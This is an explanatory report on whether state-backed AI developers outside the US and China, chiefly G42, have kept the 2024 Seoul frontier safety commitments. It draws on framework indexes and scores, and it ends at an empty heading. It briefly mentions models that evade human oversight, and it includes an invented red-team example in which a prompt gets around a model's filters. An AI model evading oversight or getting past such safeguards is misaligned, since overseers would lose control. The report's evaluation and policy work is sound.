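# How state-backed AI developers outside the United States and China have kept the 2024 Seoul safety commitments

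## What the Seoul commitments ask, and which state-backed developers signed

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are a voluntary pledge by organisations that build advanced AI models. The United Kingdom and South Korea announced the pledge on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. They co-hosted the summit as a follow-up to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Sixteen developers signed at the start, and four more had joined by February 2025. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it will find, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Each also promised to hold back a model if it could not reduce those risks enough.

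The pledge drew on frameworks of this kind that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation. It extended the practice to developers in more countries. Six of these developers have ties to their own governments: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics in South Korea, Mistral AI in France, and Cohere in Canada.

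### The text of the pledge

The pledge has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". Most of the detail is under Outcome 1, which covers identifying, assessing and managing risk. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the official page, contains the full text.

Paragraph I covers risk assessment. Signatories will assess their frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should look at what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. They should also consider results from outside evaluators, including their home governments, again as appropriate. (The phrase occurs four times in the eight paragraphs, and each time it leaves the decision with the company.)

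Under Paragraph II, a signatory must set a threshold at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate measures against it. It must then check whether a model has reached that threshold, and how close it is. It should explain how it chose the threshold and give specific examples of intolerable situations. The threshold can be based on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting of use, as long as it is possible to assess a breach. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research non-profit that works on frontier model safety, shows that most developers with a published policy have chosen capability thresholds. These are levels of model ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt.

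Under paragraph III, signatories explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or by protecting unreleased model weights (the model's trained parameters). Under paragraph IV, when a model reaches a threshold anyway, the developer may continue only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

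Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a model that gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, and tests show that a new model does this. The developer adds safeguards and tests again. If the model still gives that help, the developer must not release it and may have to stop developing it. The developer itself picks the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the safeguards suffice. *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024) reports that Fran Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called this arrangement "problematic".

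Developers that publish open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download, cannot recall a released model, so they have to apply paragraph IV before release. TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, said at the signing that the institute was committed to open-sourcing its language models. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) carries her statement and others from G42 and Cohere, but none from Mistral, Naver or Samsung. Kiril Evtimov of G42 spoke of "rigorous safety frameworks and transparent governance". Aidan Gomez of Cohere welcomed a growing focus on "the most pressing concerns", which he said included disinformation, data security and bias.

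In paragraph V, signatories make a general promise to keep investing in the commitments in the first four paragraphs. Outcome 2, on accountability, contains only paragraph VI, in which they promise to adhere to the first five paragraphs, review their internal governance, and assign roles and sufficient resources.

Outcome 3 concerns transparency. Under paragraph VII, signatories report publicly on how they carry out the earlier paragraphs. They may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to society to justify it. They should still share these details with trusted actors, including their home governments, as appropriate. Paragraph VIII requires them to explain how, if at all, outsiders help assess their models, their framework and their adherence to it.

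In the preamble, signatories also promise to follow current best practices, such as red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publicly reporting what models can and cannot do. The preamble allows them to change their approach as the science develops, but they must publicly announce and explain any change.

The Seoul commitments do not define "severe risk". The closest official guide is a ministerial statement that 27 countries and the European Union agreed at the same summit. According to Jackson's list, the signatories included Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which are home to all six developers. The statement's examples, as the law firm Freshfields summarised them, are models that help malicious actors acquire chemical or biological weapons and models that can evade human oversight. Later frameworks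 commonly add large cyberattacks.

### Deadline, legal status and the word "frontier"

Signatories had to publish their frameworks by the next summit, the Paris AI Action Summit. It opened on 10 February 2025, a little under nine months after the signing.

The pledge is voluntary, and it names no monitor, complaints procedure or penalty. A signatory that missed the deadline risked only its reputation. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, told Jackson that he had seen no mention of consequences. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, the British technology ministry said the agreements "speak for themselves" when a reporter asked whether it would push for mandatory commitments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge in the UK government release, but added that other regulatory measures would have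 to accompany it.

A second weakness is how the pledge defines frontier AI. It covers only highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and few developers have such a model at any given time. A company some way behind the leaders could say that none of its models qualifies, and that it therefore has nothing to assess or hold back.

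The claim would be true of many government-backed models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of "sovereign AI" projects, in which governments outside the United States and China pay for domestic AI capacity. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) found that all the models these projects had trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Size is only a rough proxy for ability, and the finding does not establish where any one of the six signatories stands relative to the frontier.

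The definition may well excuse a company from applying paragraphs I to IV to a particular weak model, but it is a much weaker excuse for publishing no framework at all. The sixteen named organisations undertook to publish a framework by a fixed date, and the UK government announced that they "will each publish safety frameworks" without any condition about the strength of their models. A developer below the frontier also needs a published test for when it has reached the frontier.

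### Who signed

The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records the addition of the four later signatories on 7 February 2025, the Friday before the Paris summit opened. The news service MLex (2025) named them the same day.

| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Added by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
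| China | Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| France | Mistral AI | |
| Canada | Cohere | |

The six state-backed developers are thus all the signatories from outside the United States and China, which leaves no company without government ties to compare them with. Any effect of state backing could therefore appear only as a difference between developers with strong and weak ties, or between those with different kinds of ties.

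State backing can take five forms:

- **Ownership:** the developer is a public body, or the government holds a controlling share.
- **Investment:** the government or a state fund puts in money, as a grant or for a minority stake.
- **Computing power:** the government pays for or allocates the chips and data centres that a developer needs.
- **Contracts:** public bodies buy the developer's models or hire it to build infrastructure.
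- **Political promotion:** leaders present the company as a national asset.

This is a wide definition. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) is stricter and counts only projects with both a documented instrument, such as a law or a contract, and a material contribution. It excludes verbal endorsements and contracts under which a government mainly buys ready-made AI services, so promotion alone would not count as backing. Promotion is the weakest of the five, but it belongs on the list because a government that has staked its prestige on a company may treat that company differently.

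| Developer | Home country | Main tie to the government |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Contracts: its infrastructure supports Abu Dhabi's government AI cloud |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Ownership: a government research laboratory |
| Naver | South Korea | Public programme: a private internet company that took part in the state's project for national AI models |
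| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Promotion: a private manufacturer of national industrial importance; the weakest tie |
| Mistral AI | France | Promotion: privately controlled, with the president's public support |
| Cohere | Canada | Investment: privately controlled, with a federal equity commitment since October 2026 |

The two Emirati developers, TII and G42, have the closest ties to the state. TII is part of the state. G42's unit Core42 supplies the infrastructure for a sovereign cloud that an Abu Dhabi government department sponsors. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* gives the project's budget as $3.54 billion. Samsung has the weakest ties, and calling it state-backed stretches the term.

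Private investors control Mistral and Cohere, however close their leaders are to ministers. According to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026), President Emmanuel Macron has made Mistral a standard-bearer of French innovation, but its money comes from well beyond France. Samsung, which also signed the pledge, is now a major investor in Mistral and led its €3 billion funding round in September 2026, according to Euronews' *Mistral AI lève un montant record de 3 milliards d'euros* (2026). American, Asian and Gulf investors also hold shares, and *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?* (Boero, 2026) asks how far the "French champion" still controls its own capital.

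Canada's stake in Cohere cannot explain anything the company published or left out in early 2025, because Canada committed the equity, up to C$1.6 billion, on 29 October 2026, more than twenty months after the Paris deadline. Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) describes this as a commercial investment alongside private investors that include NVIDIA, another signatory. Trinh's *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (2026) describes the stake as part ownership by taxpayers.

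State ties also complicate the pledge itself, under which home governments may supply evaluation results, advise on thresholds and receive information that the public does not see. A government that owns or funds a developer has an interest in its success, and the pledge has no rule for this conflict. Such a government may be lenient with the company, but it also has more means than most to insist on answers. Cohere's home government will also be hard to identify after a planned merger with the German developer Aleph Alpha. The pledge defines the home government as that of the country where an organisation has its headquarters, and *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the company will have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin under the merger agreement.

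### Four steps of follow-through

A developer keeps the pledge in four steps, each of which rests on a particular part of the text.

1. **It publishes a framework.** The preamble sets this duty and its deadline. A framework that came out after 10 February 2025 counts, but as late.
2. **The framework covers severe risks.** It needs thresholds for such risks, measures to stay below them and a process for a model that crosses them (paragraphs II to IV). A general statement on responsible AI does not meet this step. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, treats IBM this way: the company summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks.
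3. **The developer applies it to real models.** Evidence would include test results for a named model, set against the framework's own thresholds (paragraphs I, VI and VII).
4. **The developer does not weaken it without explanation.** Revision is allowed. The preamble requires public reasons for it.

Eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not taken the first step of publishing a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

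A developer that completes one step may still fail at the next, as xAI, the American developer of the Grok models, did. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for test results, although its framework promised to share such results. A draft of that framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities, and the final version of the framework, published in August, no longer included them.

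The third step is the hardest to check from outside. Paragraph VII lets a company withhold sensitive details from the public and share them with its home government, so a developer may have tested its models thoroughly and shown the results only to officials. A lack of published results is therefore weaker evidence of a breach at this step than at the others. This exception does not cover the framework itself. If a developer has never published one, outsiders have no thresholds to judge its models against and no earlier version to compare with a revision.

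## How outsiders check whether a signatory has kept its word

The Seoul commitments do not appoint a monitor, so non-profit groups have taken on the checking. METR records which frameworks exist and what they contain. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which researches AI risk management, scored the text of the frameworks in detail. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their wider conduct as well. All three depend mainly on what the companies choose to publish.

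### Which frameworks exist, and what is in them

METR compares the published frameworks by looking for nine common elements. The latest version of its comparison, from December 2025, covers twelve frameworks.

| Element | What the framework should contain | Frameworks with it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards | 9 |
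| Model weight security | Measures against theft of the weights | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against misuse of a model's dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | A commitment to hold back a model until safeguards are ready | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | A commitment to stop building a model until safeguards are ready | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Tests designed not to underestimate the model | 7 |
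| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When and how often the company will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight of how the company applies the framework | 12 |
| Updating | A process for revising the framework | 12 |

Some of these elements correspond to duties in the pledge. For example, Paragraph IV requires a condition for halting deployment, which three of the twelve frameworks lack. A missing capability threshold is less serious on its own, because the pledge also accepts other kinds of threshold. G42's framework has all nine elements, Naver's has five and Cohere's has four.

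The comparison records only whether an element is present. A framework gets credit for accountability if it states an intention to set up oversight, however weak that oversight would be. METR warns that listing a document in its index does not mean it endorses the substance.

METR's index is more useful for spotting revisions. It links to nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from the first in September 2023 to version 3.4, so anyone can compare the wording and see what Anthropic dropped.

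### How many signatories have published

Stelling and colleagues, who closed their assessment before February 2026, found that twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework and six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, TII and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, published documents of a different kind, so METR lists them separately. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), written by independent experts, also gives a figure of twelve companies and adds that implementation can be mixed.

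In an earlier and stricter test, the Midas Project (2025), a civil-society group, checked the sixteen original signatories against each component of the promise shortly after the deadline. It found that most had fallen short on at least one, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, the group's tracker showed six companies complying fully, four complying partially and six falling short.

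No newer count of all twenty signatories seems to be public. In November 2026, METR's comparison still listed twelve with published frameworks, but its text dated from December 2025. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had no published framework. It did not examine the other six companies missing from METR's list, so the number with frameworks may now be higher than twelve.

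### How strong the text is

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score. Within each dimension, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they consider more important.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
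|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | How the company finds risks and works out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk the company accepts, and how it measures this | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who audits and what the company discloses | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | | **18%** | **54%** |

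Each criterion has a seven-step scale. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the matter, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps, 90% for excellent treatment and 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher initially scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

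One criterion, for example, is whether a framework defines the company's risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, for every kind of risk. The company can describe a scenario instead of giving a number. Meta scored 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent in each domain, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI, which scored 50%, gives a figure for misuse (more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage) but sets no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

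The score then goes into a weighted average with scores on related criteria. No company scored above 10% for setting a tolerance that combines the probability of harm with its severity, and almost all scored zero on how they had arrived at their tolerance. Meta's 75% therefore fell to 22% for risk tolerance as a whole, still the highest of the twelve companies. It scored 27% for the risk analysis dimension and 21% overall.

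Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The researchers also took the best score any company had earned on each criterion and applied the usual weights, to see what was already achievable. A company that adopted all these practices would score 54%, three times the median. Each practice already appears in some company's framework, so low scores may partly reflect choice. This is most plausible for governance, where companies could copy risk committees and internal audits from banking and aviation. In risk analysis, the combined best practices reach only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet.

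A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the benchmark, which the researchers call aspirational, goes well beyond the pledge. It awards points for an executive risk officer and an annual outside audit, neither of which the pledge requires. A median score of 18% therefore does not mean that the typical company kept 18% of its commitments.

A high score can also mislead, because the criteria test only whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company could score well with a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top scorer was not one of the five companies that the researchers regard as leaders in model capabilities. The leaders may have something to learn from these companies. But companies with weaker models may also be under less pressure to carry out what they write, as Stelling and colleagues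 acknowledge, and so find it easier to publish ambitious promises. The same caution applies to any state-backed developer behind the frontier.

SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, because it helped write G42's framework, which then came third with 24%. The study discloses this and publishes the reasons for all 780 scores so that others can check them.

### How the companies behave

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in its Summer 2026 index. The indicators cover six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute gave seven experts in AI and its governance the evidence it had collected up to 3 June 2026, along with the companies' replies to a survey. The experts graded the domains they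 knew best from A to F and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get each company's overall grade. Anthropic came first with a C+, and Mistral came last with an F.

The evidence includes safety tests on named models, outside testing before release and reported incidents. It is therefore more relevant than the other two instruments to whether companies apply their frameworks to real models. The indicator for the Seoul commitments records only whether a company signed, whether it published a framework and how far it has put the framework into practice. Anthropic's entry lists its framework as "substantially implemented", based on the company's own survey answer. Mistral did not return the survey.

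The grades for safety frameworks don't directly measure follow-through either. Alibaba Cloud, which never signed the pledge and has no published framework, received a D−, partly because of its dedicated safety team. Mistral, which signed but has no framework, received an F. The framework assessment also uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, although the panel does its own grading. Agreement between the two assessments is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations.

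Outside assessments do not always agree. SaferAI's study, by Stelling and colleagues, put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the panel gave Google DeepMind a C overall and Meta a D+. The study covers only the companies' frameworks, and Google DeepMind's has more discretionary wording. The panel also considers factors such as model documentation and safety research, where a company can do well without promising much.

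Both assessments found that companies had weakened their commitments. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework line by line. The older version set a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The newer one refers only to "historical rates", and the researchers found no clear justification for such changes. Anthropic gave extensive public reasons when it removed its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026. That explanation met the pledge's requirement to explain changes, even though the policy became weaker.

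The index covers only one of the six state-backed developers, Mistral. The institute chose companies by their place on a model leaderboard and their continued investment in frontier systems, and made sure to include at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. METR's comparison and SaferAI's study leave out companies without a framework for severe risks, so TII and Samsung have no score in any of the three assessments.

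### What published evidence can prove

None of these groups can see what happens inside a company. Stelling and colleagues take each framework at face value, so they may underrate a careful company that writes little down or overrate one that promises much and does little. They say outsiders cannot tell these two kinds of company apart without independent audits. The Future of Life Institute also has to assume that official company reports are truthful.

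An earlier pledge had the same problem. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what it promised.

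The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Cohere, the only one of the six state-backed developers in the study, scored 43%. On protecting model weights, eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. These zeros show how little the public could confirm more than a year after most of the companies had signed. They do not prove poor security, since a company may have good reason to keep such measures secret.

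Vague wording made the scoring harder. Two researchers scored every item separately and at first agreed on only 76% of them. They named ambiguity in the commitments as a core reason. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would count as fulfilment and require a public report, for instance after six months. The Seoul commitments require public reporting, but they set no format for it and no date except the deadline for the framework.

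Some companies also scored well on commitments that didn't apply to them. Fourteen of the sixteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. A signatory could likewise keep the Seoul commitments without doing anything if its models fall outside their narrow definition of frontier AI.

Scores in the White House study also differed by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety frameworks. Its six members at the time averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. None of the six state-backed developers was then a member. The study does not establish that membership caused the difference, but a poor record among the state-backed developers could have more to do with their distance from the leading companies than with their government ties.

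## G42: a detailed framework from an Abu Dhabi group that needs American chips

G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group that builds data centres, sells cloud services and develops language models. It met the Seoul deadline by publishing its safety framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened. The framework is more detailed than most. G42 had an unusual reason to look responsible, because at the time it could not buy the chips it needed without the US government's permission.

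### Ties to the ruling family and state funds

G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. He also chairs the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a very large sovereign fund. Mubadala, another of the emirate's sovereign funds, owns part of G42, as do foreign investors such as the American firm Silver Lake. In 2024 Mubadala and G42 became the founding partners of MGX, a state-backed AI investment company that Tahnoon also chairs.

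G42 is not publicly listed, and outsiders cannot tell exactly how much of it the state and the ruling family own, but its ties to them clearly go well beyond the government cloud contract. If Abu Dhabi's leadership wanted G42 to publish a safety framework, it probably would not need a law to make that happen.

### Microsoft's money and Washington's licences

The leading chips for training AI come from American designers such as Nvidia. Since October 2023, exporters have generally needed a US licence to send the most advanced ones to the Emirates. US officials were mainly worried about China. G42 had used Huawei equipment and held shares in Chinese technology companies, and some members of Congress suspected that American technology could reach Beijing through G42. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it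 could not work with both sides.

Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies signed an assurance agreement developed with the US and UAE governments. It covers trade controls, security and responsible AI, but the companies have not published the full text. In May, Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties for a breach through arbitration in London, a kind of enforcement that the Seoul commitments lack.

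| Date | What G42 or its partner gained | What the other side required |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment | The assurance agreement on trade controls, security and responsible AI |
| Late 2024 | A US licence for chips at a Microsoft-run site in the Emirates | Microsoft must keep out staff from countries under US arms embargoes and from blacklisted organisations |
| November 2025 | US approval for G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips | Security and reporting requirements |
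| July 2026 | No more licences for AI chips | G42 must become American within nine months |

The largest change came in July 2026. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 no longer need licences for AI chips and servers under a new Commerce Department rule, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The same exemption covers American companies operating in the Emirates, including Amazon, Apple and xAI. The UAE is the only Arab country with this export status, known as A:5, according to Ata's *Major US boost for UAE*.

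*Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports the condition that G42 become American, which the company would have to meet by around April 2027. If that means moving its headquarters to the United States, the US government would become G42's home government under the Seoul commitments.

G42 needs many of these chips for a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that the two countries announced in May 2025. One gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, a data centre that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The partners planned to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026. In July 2026 Mattone described G42's project as the largest computing centre outside the United States and said it was still under construction.

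Some critics of the new rule fear that Chinese customers could rent the computing power, according to Mattone. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants the Commerce Secretary to testify about the security risks. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that the department promised to "favorably review" chip applications involving MGX, which had made a $2 billion investment using a cryptocurrency from a company with ties to the Trump family. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Combs (2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has called some of the commentary inaccurate and argues that the change will strengthen AI security.

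Most of these known requirements concern who can access the chips. They have little to do with the subject of the safety framework, which is whether a G42 model could help someone make a weapon.

### Two thresholds and a shortcut

The framework has two capability thresholds, which METR quotes in full. A model crosses the biological threshold if it enables a person with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps design new biological weapons with much greater potential for damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it automates powerful attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" in a way that could cause critical damage. Neither definition contains a number, so G42 has to judge what counts as powerful or critical.

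G42's press release makes its framework sound broader than it is. The release mentions thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks", but the summary on G42's website lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as potential future additions. The framework therefore leaves out models that can evade human oversight, one of the two examples in the Seoul ministers' statement.

G42 tests a model in two stages. It first runs the model on public and in-house benchmarks. If the model does worse on the relevant public benchmarks than another developer's model that is definitively below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own is too. Otherwise it tests the model in depth, using fine-tuning, careful prompting and software tools to bring out the model's full abilities and overcome its refusals. It may also test models in the language they are for, such as Arabic or Hindi.

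The shortcut makes sense for a developer some way behind the leaders, since it would be wasteful to run expensive biology tests on a model that a well-understood rival model already outperforms. But it depends on a good comparison. A benchmark that most models pass cannot distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, and a general benchmark could miss a model's unusual strength in one field.

### Four levels of safeguards

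G42's framework requires stronger safeguards for a model that crosses a threshold. It has one scale of safeguards against misuse of a product and another against theft of the model weights. The descriptions below combine the goals that METR quotes with the measures on G42's summary page.

| Level | Deployment: protection against misuse | Security: protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards, with nothing new for catastrophic risks | Nothing new; G42 may publish the weights |
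| 2 | Even a determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks; real-time monitoring and prompt filtering | Theft is highly unlikely, even by state-sponsored groups; access controls and simulated attacks |
| 3 | Safeguards resist sophisticated attempts to get round them; red-teaming and release in phases | Weights are safe from concerted attempts with state support; encryption, and access only with several people's approval |
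| 4 | Safeguards resist concerted attempts with state support | Weights are safe from concerted attempts with state support |

G42's two highest security levels are hard to tell apart because their stated goals are almost the same. Stelling and colleagues still gave G42 90% for its security goals, the best score of any company on that criterion. They gave it 50% for the precision of its security measures and only 10% for proof that the measures would be enough. They also found that G42 describes its deployment measures in detail for the first three levels but not for the fourth.

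G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the required level of deployment safeguards, and it must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required level of security.

### From a test result to a release decision

Suppose G42 trains a new coding model and wants to sell access to it. The figures in this example are invented, but the steps follow the framework.

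1. **First tests.** The model solves 60% of the tasks on a public hacking benchmark. The comparison model, which is definitively below the cyber threshold, solves 35%. G42 therefore cannot presume that its model is below the threshold. With a score of 30%, it could have stopped here.
2. **In-depth tests.** Engineers train away the model's refusals and give it hacking tools. It breaks into a realistic copy of a power company's network and shuts down the controls without human help. G42 concludes that the model has crossed the threshold.
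3. **Safeguards.** The model now probably needs level 2 on both scales. The framework implies this, because it gives level 3 as an example of what a later, more advanced threshold would require. G42 adds monitoring and filters and tightens access to the weights.
4. **Second check.** Red-teamers find a prompt that reliably gets round the filters. The deployment safeguards have not reached level 2, so G42 must restrict deployment. If the red-teamers could also steal the weights, it would have to pause further development.
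5. **Decision.** The engineers fix the weakness, new attacks fail, and G42's governance board reviews the result. G42 may then offer the model through its own service. It should not publish the weights, since its summary page mentions open release only at security level 1.
6. **Revision.** G42 must now add a higher threshold to the framework, with stronger safeguards to match.

The fourth step is the weak point because "restricted" could mean that G42 sells the model only to selected customers, whereas the Seoul commitments require a company, in extreme cases, not to deploy it at all. Stelling and colleagues scored G42's policy on halting at 25%, compared with 50% for the best companies.

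### Who oversees it

A Frontier AI Governance Board of four senior staff oversees the framework. According to the Emirati newspaper Aletihad, its members at launch were chief responsible AI officer Andrew Jackson, head of technology risk Alexander Trafton, general counsel Martin Edelman and head of responsible AI Adele O'Herlihy. The board reviews G42's most capable models, investigates possible breaches and reports serious ones to the group's executive committee, which must also approve any change to the framework.

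G42 promised several further checks:

- a report on its capability tests for the board and the executive committee at least every six months;
- internal audits of whether staff follow the framework;
- an external audit every year, and an annual external review of the framework itself;
- a public transparency report every year.

This is strong on paper. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 90% for having a dedicated risk committee of managers, which they found at no other company, and 90% for external audits, also the best score. But they gave it zero for oversight by its board of directors and for naming a person responsible for each risk. The governance board consists entirely of employees and reports to executives who also run the business.

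### How good is the score?

The framework has all nine of METR's common elements. Stelling and colleagues gave it a score of 24%, which placed G42 third of twelve, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, but their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework.

| Dimension | G42's score | Place among the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 17% | 6th |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 18% | 6th |
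| Risk treatment | 24% | 5th |
| Risk governance | 38% | 2nd |
| **Overall** | **24%** | **3rd** |

G42 ranks high because of its governance score. It would rank fifth on the average of the other three dimensions, with Meta and Google DeepMind also ahead of it. It scored only 2% on measures against loss of control, which is unsurprising because its framework has no threshold for that risk.

G42's press release credits METR as well as SaferAI with supporting the framework's development, and METR had published the first version of its list of common elements six months before the launch. It is therefore not surprising that the framework includes everything on METR's list. The two groups' favorable assessments may both be correct, but they are weaker evidence than similar assessments from groups that had not advised the company.

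### What G42 has done since

The plan had three phases. In the first six months, G42 would set up its governance, basic security and capability definitions. In the next six it would expand safeguards, red-teaming and monitoring. After a year it would move on to continuous improvement, new safety technology and more work with outsiders. If the schedule started at publication, the third phase began in February 2026.

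By December 2026 G42 should therefore have at least three internal test reports, one external audit, one external review and one public transparency report. The internal reports were never meant for the public, and none of the other items has been confirmed. In May 2026, fifteen months after the launch, a page on G42's website, the obvious place to look, offered the framework for download but did not mention a transparency report or an audit. G42 could have published a report elsewhere or later, so this does not prove that it broke its promise.

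G42 had named its governance board by the time of the launch. It also introduced an "X-Risks Leaderboard", which Finance Middle East describes as an open platform for testing models for risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The leaderboard uses safety tests from Inception, G42's AI unit. It shows that G42 had tools for the first stage of testing, and it goes further than the framework on chemistry. To keep the pledge, however, G42 would also have to name one of its own models, compare its result with the threshold and state which safeguards follow.

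A partial example is K2 Think, an open-weight reasoning model that G42 launched with Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in September 2025. Its technical report includes useful tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to get round its safeguards, but these measure only how the model behaves with its safeguards on. The framework calls for assessing what a model could do for an attacker who has removed them, which matters more for a model that anyone can download and retrain.

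G42's models may well be too weak for any of this to have been difficult. The 2023 and 2024 versions of Jais, its family of Arabic and English models, had at most 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models today. Under the framework's shortcut, G42 could probably have cleared them with a single benchmark comparison. But publishing that comparison would also be easy, and it would give outsiders their first evidence that G42 applies the framework to actual releases.

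There is no sign that G42 has weakened the framework. METR's index showed no update to it by December 2025, and the May 2026 page does not mention one. G42 may simply not have revised it. But the company promised a yearly external review, and nearly two years is a long time for a document about AI testing to stay the same.

### State direction or American pressure?

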